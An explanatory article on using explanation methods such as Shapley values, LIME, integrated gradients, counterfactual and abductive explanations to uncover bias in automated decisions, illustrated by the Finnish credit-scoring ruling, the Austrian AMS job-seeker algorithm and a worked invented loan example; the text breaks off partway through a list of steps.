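# Using explanations of AI decisions to find bias and faulty reasoning

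## What kinds of bias and faulty reasoning can an explanation reveal?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, invite an applicant to interview or refer a patient for treatment. Most of these systems learn patterns from training data, which are records of past cases and their outcomes, and apply those patterns to new people. Each item of information a system uses about a person, such as income or postcode, is called a feature. Since no programmer wrote the patterns as rules, it can be hard to say why the system accepted one person and turned another away. Explanation methods are used to find what a decision depended on, and researchers build them partly to check whether it depended on something it should not have.

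An explanation can reveal that a system judged someone by statistics about groups they belong to instead of their own finances. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* (2019) describes such a case. In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender Svea Ekonomi turned him down. The company first told him that it didn't have to justify its decision, then that it had relied on a score from an outside service. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The man had no payment defaults on record, and nobody had asked about his income. His score was based on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. The scoring system awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group, so men got fewer points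 than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ordered the company to stop or face a 100,000-euro fine. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary from the network of European equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. The practice may persist, since Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2026), reported in April that some credit institutions had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

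The ombudsman's inquiry explained the refusal in two ways. It listed the features behind the score, and it stated what would have had to be different for the man to get his loan. For systems too complicated to read directly, Shapley values provide the first kind of explanation and counterfactual explanations provide the second. Either kind can explain one decision (why this man got no loan) or the whole model (how it scores men in general). Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that an explanation reveals bias when it shows a system relying on an identity category or a stand-in for one.

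An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents, such as a credit scorer, make a single decision, while others act over many steps. When an agent takes many steps, the fault may lie in how one step led to the next as well as in the weight given to any feature.

### The Austrian employment algorithm

In October 2018 the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, announced a system for sorting job seekers by their prospects. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, pieced together its workings from official documents. It used two predictions and two thresholds:

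- Group A: a chance above 66% of at least three months' employment within the next seven months. These people would get less support, on the assumption that they would find work anyway.
- Group C: a chance below 25% of at least six months' employment within the next two years. These people would also get less support, and the service would hand them over to an outside institution.
- Group B: everyone else. Most of the money would go here, because in the service's experience expensive programmes did little for the other two groups.

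The features were sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care obligations, occupation, regional labour market and work history. In the published description, each value of a feature has a weight. The system adds the weights that apply to a person to get a total, z, and converts z into a chance between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). "Female" had a weight of −0.14 in the example that the service's contractor published.

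A reader can turn a table of weights like this directly into a list of reasons, but the list has two limits. First, the full system had 96 models for different populations, time spans and stages of unemployment, so the weights in one need not hold in another. Second, the formula was itself a kind of explanation. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) note in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that it stood in for a different sorting procedure, whose exact details the service never published.

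### Six faults

Between them the Finnish and Austrian systems illustrate most of the faults that people hope to catch with explanations.

- Direct use of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. The Finnish scorer gave men fewer points for being men.
- Use of a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. Allhutter and colleagues warn that the Austrian score for the regional labour market could come to represent ethnic minorities.
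- A spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The Finnish tribunal in effect put place of residence here, holding that nobody can deduce a person's ability to repay from it, even with statistics.
- An effect that runs the wrong way. In the Austrian model for young adults, having taken an educational course through the service lowered the predicted chance of a job (a weight of −0.31). Presumably caseworkers had sent people with poorer prospects on courses, since it would be odd for the courses themselves to do the damage.
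- Label bias, a fault in the outcome that the system learned to predict. The mathematician Paola Lopez (2021), in *Bias does not equal bias*, cites a US health-care algorithm that predicted medical costs in place of medical need, and so underrated how ill Black patients were.
- Reasons that change between like cases. The Austrian system counted care obligations against women and ignored them in men.

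The last of these is easy to check by hand, using the weights that Achterhold and colleagues list for young adults. Suppose three newly registered 22-year-olds are healthy, have vocational schooling, are looking for service jobs in the best-scoring type of region, and have no earlier spells or courses on record. For a childless woman, the weights are −0.30 (the starting value), +0.20 (female), +0.29 (age), +1.10 (schooling) and −0.15 (newly registered). They sum to 1.14, a chance of about 76%, which puts her in group A. For a woman with a child, the model subtracts 1.05, which lowers the chance to about 52% and puts her in group B. It subtracts nothing for a man's child, so a father's total is 0.94, a chance of about 72%, which puts him in group A. A list of reasons would therefore include the child only for the mother. The head of the AMS defended the rule by saying that, in the data, care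 obligations had minimal impact on men's job prospects.

### A shift and an injustice

The mother in that example gets a much lower score because of her child, so she gets more help. It is not obvious whether anyone has wronged her.

Part of the difficulty is that "bias" can mean either a measurable shift in decisions or an unfair one. Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Algorithmic Bias*, defines the term broadly enough to include both unjust outcomes and those that are merely inaccurate or disparate. In the narrower sense, bias is a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute, which anyone with access to the system can measure. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate question that depends on what the decision does to people and on what the law or morality allows. Lopez uses anti-discrimination law to decide which biases are undesirable. In her sense, a lower score for being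 a woman is an undesirable bias, but a lower score for less schooling is not, because Austrian law does not protect educational status.

The notorious −0.14 shows how much the two senses can differ. The published weights belong to the short-term prediction, which decides only who enters group A. A small deduction there makes a woman slightly more likely to end up in group B, where the support is. The danger is at the other threshold, where a low long-term score moves a person from group B to group C. Lopez points out that someone with a single disadvantage might well stay in group B, while a woman over 50 with care duties and a non-EU passport collects several deductions at once and risks group C. So a reader who sees "female: −0.14" learns that sex changed the score, but not whether the change hurt the woman being scored.

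Lawyers also distinguish unequal treatment from disparate impact. Unequal treatment means handling someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, known in European law as indirect discrimination, means applying a rule that is neutral on its face but burdens one protected group more than others. The Finnish case was one of unequal treatment. According to an earlier release from the regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), the tribunal's view was that using sex as a factor is prohibited without exception, using native language is particularly reprehensible, and using age may be acceptable mainly for young people.

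The Austrian dispute over ethnicity was about disparate impact. The AMS argued that its system broke no anti-discrimination law because ethnic descent was not among the features. Allhutter and colleagues reply that the service ran separate models for people with a "migration background", which very likely correlates with ethnic descent, and that a high proportion of refugees were put in group C. Settling a dispute about disparate impact requires counting the outcomes for each group, although a complete list of features can largely settle one about unequal treatment.

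### Fairness to groups and to individuals

Counting of that kind is the business of group fairness, which asks for equal rates across groups. There is more than one rate to choose from. Write Ŷ = 1 when the system predicts that a person will find work. One measure is the difference in how often it does so:

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | man)

Zero means parity. Another measure compares groups by how often the system wrongly expected people who stayed out of work to find a job. People misjudged this way lose help they needed.

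Achterhold and colleagues calculated both for a reconstruction of the Austrian young-adult model, using survey and employment records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. In the test data, women found work 9 percentage points more often than men, but the model rated them as likely to find work 19 points more often. Among people who stayed out of work, the model also mistakenly gave women high ratings 19 points more often than men. These gaps are in the opposite direction from what the public controversy would suggest. The weights explain why, since the version for young adults adds 0.20 to the total for "female". The test set held only about 200 people, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their exact size.

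Equal shares and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when the groups actually differ in how often they find work. Choosing between them is a judgement about what fairness requires, and it has to be made before using an explanation to look for bias.

Individual fairness instead requires a system to treat similar cases similarly, but it is hard to say which cases are similar. A critic of the Austrian rule would consider a mother and a father with the same qualifications similar, while the AMS would not. Even when people agree on which cases are similar, hard thresholds can mean they are treated differently. Job seekers with long-term chances of 24% and 26% are similar by almost any standard, but the system would send the first to an outside institution and give the second access to its main programmes.

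### Lopez's three kinds of bias

When an explanation reveals a shift that everyone agrees is harmful, what to do about it depends on where it came from. Lopez built her classification to guide that decision. It is based on whether the data deviate systematically from the reality they should describe and, if so, whether the deviation results from a structural inequality in society.

Technical bias is a deviation that doesn't stem from social inequality. The Austrian model learned from labour-market records that began in 2015, and the pandemic then disrupted tourism, retail and construction, so its predictions described a job market that no longer existed. Socio-technical bias is a deviation that stems from inequality. The AMS database allowed only "male" and "female", although Austrian law recognises more than two genders. The US health-cost algorithm is another example, because low spending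 on Black patients made them look healthier than they were. Societal bias involves no deviation, because the data correctly record that society disadvantages a group, as when women find work less often than men with otherwise identical records.

Lopez concedes that the boundaries are blurry and that the two-gender database could count as societal bias instead. The distinction still matters because different kinds of bias need different remedies. Better data or a better target can in principle fix the first two kinds. For societal bias, she argues that repairing the model is the wrong aim, because the model predicts by telling groups apart and would fail if the data were balanced.

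That last claim looks too strong. When Achterhold and colleagues adjusted the reconstructed model's predictions to even out its errors between the sexes, the 19-point gap in ratings shrank to 2 points and accuracy fell only from 67% to 64%. However, 38% of the people the adjusted model expected to find work did so, down from 50%. Lopez's argument about how the model is used is stronger. The same weights could serve as a diagnosis of the labour market if the service spent most on the people with the lowest scores.

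The AMS in effect blamed societal bias when it said that its system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Allhutter and colleagues object that the system partly creates this reality. If people in group C get less help and so stay unemployed, their records enter the next round of training data and confirm the prediction. They also note that the AMS could lawfully collect data on how employers recruit and hire, but left such data out of the model. Because the model had no feature for employers' conduct, any effect of discrimination by employers had to appear as a property of the job seeker.

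The courts never settled whether the scores were fair. The data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, and on 1 September 2025 a federal court ruled in favour of Austria's public employment service (AMS) because advisers could overrule the system, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). By then there was nothing to revive, because the service had had to delete everything in 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

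### What a list of reasons leaves out

Direct use of a protected attribute is the easiest fault to see, provided the list is complete and matches what the system did. An effect that runs the wrong way is also visible if the list gives the direction of each effect and the reader has some idea which direction to expect. Proxies and spurious correlations are only partly visible. The feature appears by name, but "regional labour market" looks like a sensible reason until someone checks what it correlates with and whether the connection is real. Readers cannot tell from a single explanation that the reasons change between similar cases. The father's list looks unremarkable until someone compares it with the mother's.

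An explanation may not reveal label bias at all, because it shows how a system reached its prediction but not whether the system was predicting the right thing. If a hospital's algorithm predicts cost, an accurate explanation might cite past admissions and prescriptions, which a doctor would probably consider reasonable grounds for calling a patient high-risk. To find the fault, someone has to check what the system learned to predict and compare that with how ill the patients were.

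## How do explanation methods show what a decision rests on?

Explanation methods report different things about a decision, and the differences are easiest to see when they all explain the same one. Take an invented lender that scores applicants on three features, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (I), long job tenure (T) and a postcode that the lender has flagged as risky (P). The score is

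Score = 40 + 20I + 20T − 20P − 10P(1 − T)

and an applicant needs 55 points to get a loan. The last term takes a further 10 points from people who combine a flagged postcode with short tenure. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. There are eight possible kinds of applicant:

| Income | Tenure | Postcode | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
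| High | Long | Ordinary | 80 | Approved |
| High | Short | Ordinary | 60 | Approved |
| High | Long | Flagged | 60 | Approved |
| Low | Long | Ordinary | 60 | Approved |
| Low | Short | Ordinary | 40 | Refused |
| Low | Long | Flagged | 40 | Refused |
| High | Short | Flagged | 30 | Refused |
| Low | Short | Flagged | 10 | Refused |

The lender gives an applicant a score of 30 and refuses her. She has a high income, short tenure and a flagged postcode. Several of the methods explain this decision by comparing her with someone else, called the reference. The first reference is an applicant who has the same income but long tenure and an ordinary postcode, and who scores 80. An investigator would particularly want to know whether the postcode affected the decision, since it could be a proxy for ethnicity.

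### Models that people can read

Anyone who has the lender's formula needs no other explanation method. The formula shows, for every applicant at once, that a flagged postcode lowers the score by 20 points, or by 30 for people with short tenure. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the same observation, that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

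The commonest readable model is the scorecard, which adds up a fixed number of points for each feature. Retail banks have long used them, as Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. The Austrian employment model, with its table of weights, worked in much the same way. A generalised additive model relaxes the scorecard by replacing each fixed weight with a curve:

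Score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curve for age might rise until 50 and then fall. A reader can plot each curve separately and look for a stretch that makes no sense, such as one where the risk falls when it should rise.

A purely additive model cannot represent interactions, so it cannot reproduce the invented lender's last term unless its designer adds a term for that pair of features. The resulting error may be small. If all eight kinds of applicant are weighted equally, the best additive approximation is 37.5 + 20I + 25T − 25P, which is off by 2.5 points for every applicant but makes the same eight decisions as the lender.

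Some models are more readable than others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), sorts readable models into three classes. A person can work through a simulatable model in their head. A decomposable model may be too big for that, but each of its parts makes sense separately. With an algorithmically transparent model, a person can at least follow the procedure that produces the output. A model in any of these classes can still be too large to understand. *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) points out that nobody can grasp a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

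Many systems are not readable in any of these senses, or their owners keep the formula secret. The remaining methods are for those cases, and most require only that the investigator can run the model on inputs they choose.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest experiment is to replace one feature, run the model again and record how much the score changes. Researchers call this occlusion, and they also apply it to text by removing a word and to images by covering a patch.

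Giving the refused applicant long tenure raises her score from 30 to 60, and so does giving her an ordinary postcode instead. Occlusion therefore attributes 30 points to each feature, 60 in all, although she is only 50 points below the reference applicant. Each change removes the 10-point interaction, so the total counts it twice. If we instead start from the reference applicant and switch one feature at a time to the refused applicant's value, short tenure and a flagged postcode each lower the score by 20 points, and the total of 40 omits the interaction.

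Occlusion can go more badly wrong if the investigator sees only the decisions and not the scores. Consider a second refused applicant, with a low income, short tenure and a flagged postcode, who scores 10. Improving any one of these raises her score to 30 or 40, which is still too low for approval. An investigator who changed one feature at a time and watched for an approval would conclude that none of the three features mattered.

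### Shapley values

Shapley values account for interactions between features because they are computed over every possible order of the features. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between two scores.

In the loan example, we change the reference applicant's features one at a time to match the refused applicant's. If tenure changes first, it lowers the score by 20 points, from 80 to 60, and the postcode then lowers it by 30, from 60 to 30. If the postcode changes first, it lowers the score by 20 points and tenure lowers it by 30. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a value of −25, and the two values sum to −50, the difference between the applicants' scores. Income is the same for both women, so its value is 0.

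The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features, and S is any group of those features that excludes i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

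There are four possible groups S for tenure. Tenure lowers the score by 20 points when S is empty (weight 1/3) or contains only income (1/6). It lowers the score by 30 points when S contains only the postcode (1/6) or both income and the postcode (1/3). Each change has a total weight of 1/2, so the weighted average is again −25.

Lundberg and Lee built their method, SHAP, on this formula and gave an argument for preferring it. Suppose an explanation must assign each feature a number, and suppose it must meet three conditions:

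- The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a starting value.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or no less, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

They show that only Shapley values satisfy all three. If a model has no interactions and its features vary independently, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value for that feature and the average. In the Austrian young-adult model, "female" had a weight of +0.20. If half the job seekers were women, being female would get +0.10 and being male −0.10, so the explanation for a man would include his sex too.

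A Shapley value is an average over hypothetical changes, so it may not equal the effect of any real one. The first refused applicant's postcode has a value of −25, but changing it would raise her score by 30 points, and changing the postcode would never move anyone's score by exactly 25, whatever their other details. Shapley values also explain the score without taking the pass mark into account. For the second refused applicant, who has a low income, they are −20 for income and −25 each for tenure and postcode. The postcode has the same value for both applicants, although an ordinary postcode would have got the first her loan and would not have changed the decision for the second.

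### The choice of reference applicant

The proof that Shapley values are unique does not specify how to define v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe several incompatible definitions in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The calculation above uses the one they call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its value from one chosen reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review, warns that the choice of reference heavily influences the result and can be somewhat arbitrary.

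With the loan example it is possible to see how heavily. Here are the values for the same refused applicant, compared with each kind of applicant the lender approves:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Tenure | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long tenure, ordinary postcode | 80 | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Low income, long tenure, ordinary postcode | 60 | +20 | −25 | −25 |
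| High income, short tenure, ordinary postcode | 60 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| High income, long tenure, flagged postcode | 60 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 65 | +5 | −20 | −20 |

Every row is correct. But if an applicant and the reference applicant both live in a flagged postcode, the lender could truthfully report that the postcode contributed nothing. The row explains only why she scored lower than that particular person, so an investigator looking for bias has to make sure that the comparison is the right one.

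Lending rules involve the same choice. US lenders must send a refused applicant a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. The official commentary suggests two ways to find those reasons, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It is unclear whether firms use either method. If the people who just pass at the invented lender mostly have long tenure and flagged postcodes, comparing her with them will put tenure first among the reasons and may leave out the postcode.

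Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, tried the comparison on a model trained on data from Lending Club, a US loan platform. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for approval under their assumed cut-off. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, but only the second comparison showed that the other three features had contributed to the score.

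Averaging over many references, as SHAP software commonly does, makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary reference, but it can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. In Merrick and Taly's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet it was the most important feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, sometimes raising the prediction and sometimes lowering it. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of attributions as well as the mean.

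An explanation method can also fill in absent features either independently of the applicant's other features or with values typical of people who share those other features. The choice matters most when features are correlated, as a proxy is with the trait it stands in for.

### Local surrogate models

Trying every combination of features soon takes too much computation. Three features have 8 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. Practical methods therefore run the model on a sample of variations and fit a simpler model to the results.

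LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, shows what a model's decision in a single case rests on with a surrogate, a small readable model that approximates the large one on similar inputs. The method has four steps.

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a message.
2. Make many variants by removing parts at random, and run the original model on each.
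3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original case, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a chosen number of parts, and report its weights.

For the refused applicant, let "removing" a feature mean replacing it with the 80-point reference applicant's value. Both women have the same income, so it can be left out. That leaves four variants: nothing replaced (score 30), tenure replaced (60), postcode replaced (60) and both replaced (80). Suppose their weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best-fitting linear model starts at 84.4 and subtracts 26.7 each for short tenure and the flagged postcode. This gives the applicant a score of about 31, compared with her real score of 30.

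The mismatch arises because a straight-line model cannot represent the interaction. Lundberg and Lee showed that a different set of weights makes the same regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, forces the fit to match the scores of both the applicant and the reference, so it gives −25 for each feature.

LIME can expose a spurious correlation that doesn't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of messages it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern in the message headers. A reader could spot this because the words obviously have nothing to do with religion.

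The surrogate is reliable only near the case it explains, and sometimes not even there. If the original model is strongly nonlinear near the applicant's case, no linear model will fit well, though the user can measure the misfit. The chosen parts may also be the wrong ones. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that removing patches of a photograph will never reveal that a model labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone. Random sampling also introduces error, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. The cap on length keeps the explanation readable but also determines what is left out. With a cap of one feature, LIME would have to report either the refused applicant's tenure or her postcode, though the numbers give no reason to prefer either.

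### Gradients

Neural networks allow a quicker approach, because software can calculate the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes. The invented formula also has gradients if we let its features take values between 0 and 1. At the refused applicant's values, the gradient is 20 for income, 30 for tenure and −30 for the postcode.

A slope measures how sensitive the decision is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed to it. Income has a slope of 20 even though this applicant's income is already high and didn't count against them. A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the feature's value, but the result then depends on how the lender coded the data. Short tenure is coded 0, so tenure would get 30 × 0 = 0, and the postcode would appear to be the only feature that counted against the applicant. If the lender had coded short tenure as 1,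 tenure would have got −30.

Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a reference x′ to the applicant x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. On the path from the 80-point reference, the slope for tenure grows steadily from 20 to 30 as the postcode goes from ordinary to flagged. The average slope is 25, and tenure falls by 1, so tenure gets −25. The postcode also gets −25. These results match the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ in other cases. Both depend on the choice of reference in the same way.

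Sundararajan and Najmi note that the method needs slopes to exist, so it can't explain ensembles of decision trees. It also uses inputs that make no sense, such as a postcode that is half flagged.

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the user has to combine many slopes into one figure per word. Averaging the slopes keeps the direction of the word's effect, while taking their overall size discards it. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) found that overall size worked considerably better for flagging biased predictions by hate-speech detectors.

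### Counterfactual explanations

The methods described so far divide up a score. A counterfactual explanation shows a person who was refused a loan what would have got her the loan, which she may care about more. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have been offered a loan if her income had been £45,000. These explanations disclose nothing about the model's inner workings, so they appeal to firms with trade secrets.

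To find one, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who gets the desired score y′ and is as close as possible to the real applicant x. It minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the search raises λ until the score is close enough to it. The second term, d, is the distance between the two applicants. To calculate it, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

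The choice of distance strongly affects the result. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the closest inputs that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because a one-point change in grade average counted the same as a one-point change in exam score. After they rescaled the distance, the grade averages stayed realistic and the exam scores changed instead. The search also produced fractional and negative values for race until the researchers restricted it to the two codes in the data. It then changed the race of both Black students in their table to white, which was evidence that the network lowered its predictions for Black students.

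If a minimal counterfactual changes someone's race, the decision depended on race. But race may still have mattered even if the counterfactual doesn't change it, because another counterfactual might have.

The refused loan applicant is such a case. Two statements are true of her:

- With longer tenure, she would have scored 60 and been approved.
- With an ordinary postcode, she would have scored 60 and been approved.

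A lender who tells the applicant only that longer tenure would have changed the decision gives her accurate and even useful advice, but hides the role of her postcode. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones, and finds that nearly all existing tools supply sufficient ones. Longer tenure would have been sufficient for this applicant but not necessary, because a different postcode would also have changed the decision.

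Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking rule would have put another one first. In their fictional example, a lender who claims to prefer short explanations tells a woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work to be accepted. A shorter explanation was that she would have been accepted if she were a man. Cherry-picking is harder to catch in the postcode case, because the postcode and tenure explanations each change only one feature. They tie under a rule that ranks explanations with the fewest changes first, so a lender could give the tenure explanation every time without breaking the rule.

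They then tested how easily an auditor could detect the practice, using US census data on incomes and a popular tool for generating counterfactuals. A simulated provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first hundred revealed the deception. Random variation made detection harder. Because the tool stops at the first answer that works, a search that could not change sensitive features found explanations with fewer changes, on average, than an unrestricted search in 25 of 100 paired comparisons.

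Explanations can also hide a factor in a decision without anyone intending it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the widely varying explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Whether an explanation reveals a factor such as postcode can therefore depend on which algorithm produced it. Someone who already suspects the postcode can avoid this problem by running the model on the same applicant with only the postcode changed. Anyone without a particular factor in mind needs to see all the minimal counterfactuals, or at least several.

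*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) combines the two families in a version of SHAP that uses a person's own counterfactuals as the reference group. The refused applicant's two counterfactuals each score 60. Averaging over them gives −15 to tenure, −15 to the postcode and 0 to income, so the explanation still shows the postcode's effect, provided both counterfactuals are in the group.

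Barocas and colleagues describe a separate weakness of counterfactuals used as advice. A counterfactual changes a feature and holds the others fixed, but people's actions usually change several at once. Someone who takes a better-paid job to meet an income target resets their length of employment to zero, and may be refused again.

### Abductive explanations

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which identifies changes that would alter the decision, an abductive explanation gives a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. No fact can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives a simple procedure for finding such a set: start with all the facts, leave out each one in turn, and put it back if the decision could then change.

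For the applicant who scored 30, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Leave out income. Anyone with short tenure and a flagged postcode scores 30 or 10, so the refusal is still certain. Income stays out.
2. Leave out tenure as well. A person with a flagged postcode could now score 60, so tenure goes back in.
3. Leave out the postcode. A person with short tenure could also score 60, so the postcode goes back in.

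Short tenure and a flagged postcode are the only minimal set of features that guarantees the applicant will be refused, so the lender cannot give a valid abductive explanation without mentioning the postcode.

Sonna and Grastien use a related test for bias, taken from earlier work by Darwiche and Hirth. Changing a protected feature alone would reverse a decision if and only if every minimal explanation of that decision contains the feature. The applicant who scored 10 shows why every explanation must contain it. Any two of her three disadvantages guarantee a refusal, so she has three minimal explanations. Two include the postcode, but the third, low income and short tenure, does not, so an ordinary postcode would not have changed the decision. A lender could still validly give her an explanation that includes the postcode or one that doesn't.

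Counterfactual and abductive explanations describe the same facts in two ways, a duality that *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) relies on. A set of facts that guarantees the refusal has to block every route to approval. The first applicant had two routes, a change in tenure or a change in postcode, so her abductive explanation has to include both her tenure and her postcode.

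This guarantee is stronger than anything LIME or a sampled Shapley value can provide, but it takes more computation. Each step of the procedure has to establish that no combination of values for the remaining features would change the decision. This requires access to the model's logic or an exhaustive search, and it becomes very hard for large neural networks. Finding the shortest possible explanation is harder still, according to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), so programs usually look for one from which no feature can be removed.

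An abductive explanation also gives no amounts. It shows that tenure and postcode together settled the decision, but not that the applicant missed the pass mark by 25 points. The basic test detects a protected feature only when the model uses it directly. Sonna and Grastien point out that an explanation can leave out sex and still fit only men, if the facts it lists never occur together in a woman.

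## How can an explanation expose discrimination through a proxy?

A lender that never collects race may still use postcodes, which in a segregated city largely reveal an applicant's race. The lender can truthfully report that race contributed nothing to its scores, and race will not appear in the model's list of features or in any counterfactual explanation of a refusal. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes removing the protected attribute from the data as a naive way to achieve a fair procedure, which fails because other features still encode the attribute.

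An explanation can show that the postcode lowered an applicant's score, but not whether the postcode stands in for race. That depends on who lives where, and the model's formula doesn't contain that information. An investigator therefore has to combine the explanation with data on applicants' race, which may have to come from outside the lender.

### Comparing attributions between groups

Suppose a lender uses the rule

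Score = 40 + 20T − 30P

where T is 1 for long job tenure and P is 1 for a flagged postcode. An investigator finds that 60% of applicants in group A have long tenure and 10% have a flagged postcode. In group B the figures are 50% and 60%. The mean score is 40 + 12 − 3 = 49 for group A and 40 + 10 − 18 = 32 for group B, a gap of 17 points.

In an additive model like this one, each feature's share of the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between the group means:

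mean score of A − mean score of B = Σ wᵢ × (mean of xᵢ in A − mean of xᵢ in B)

| Feature | Weight | Mean in A | Mean in B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tenure | +20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Flagged postcode | −30 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 15 |
| Total | | | | 17 |

So the postcode accounts for 15 of the 17 points, although the lender never used race.

Shapley values give the same figures. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If we average these Shapley values within each group and subtract one group's result from the other's, the overall average cancels and we get the table's last column. With groups of equal size, the postcode adds 7.5 points to group A's average score and takes 7.5 from group B's. The method also works for models with interactions. The differences between groups still add up to the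 gap in mean scores, but the choice of reference then affects how the gap is divided among the features.

A feature can widen the gap in scores without changing any decisions. If the pass mark is 35, this lender approves everyone with an ordinary postcode and nobody else, so 90% of group A and 40% of group B get loans. Tenure then has no effect on who gets a loan, even though it accounts for 2 points of the gap in scores. The investigator also needs enough applicants in each group. Ferrara warns that gaps measured in small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, are often noise, and recommends statistical tests instead of a fixed threshold.

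### Gaps that cancel out

Two groups can have the same scores for different reasons. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) construct a model that adds two features. In one group the first feature averages −2 and the second +2, and in the other group the averages are reversed. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so an investigator who compared only scores would find no difference. Splitting the difference between the groups' average scores by feature gives contributions of −4 and +4, which cancel.

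To catch such cases, Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of attributions, not just averages. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train the model on one part of the data, or take a model that is already in use.
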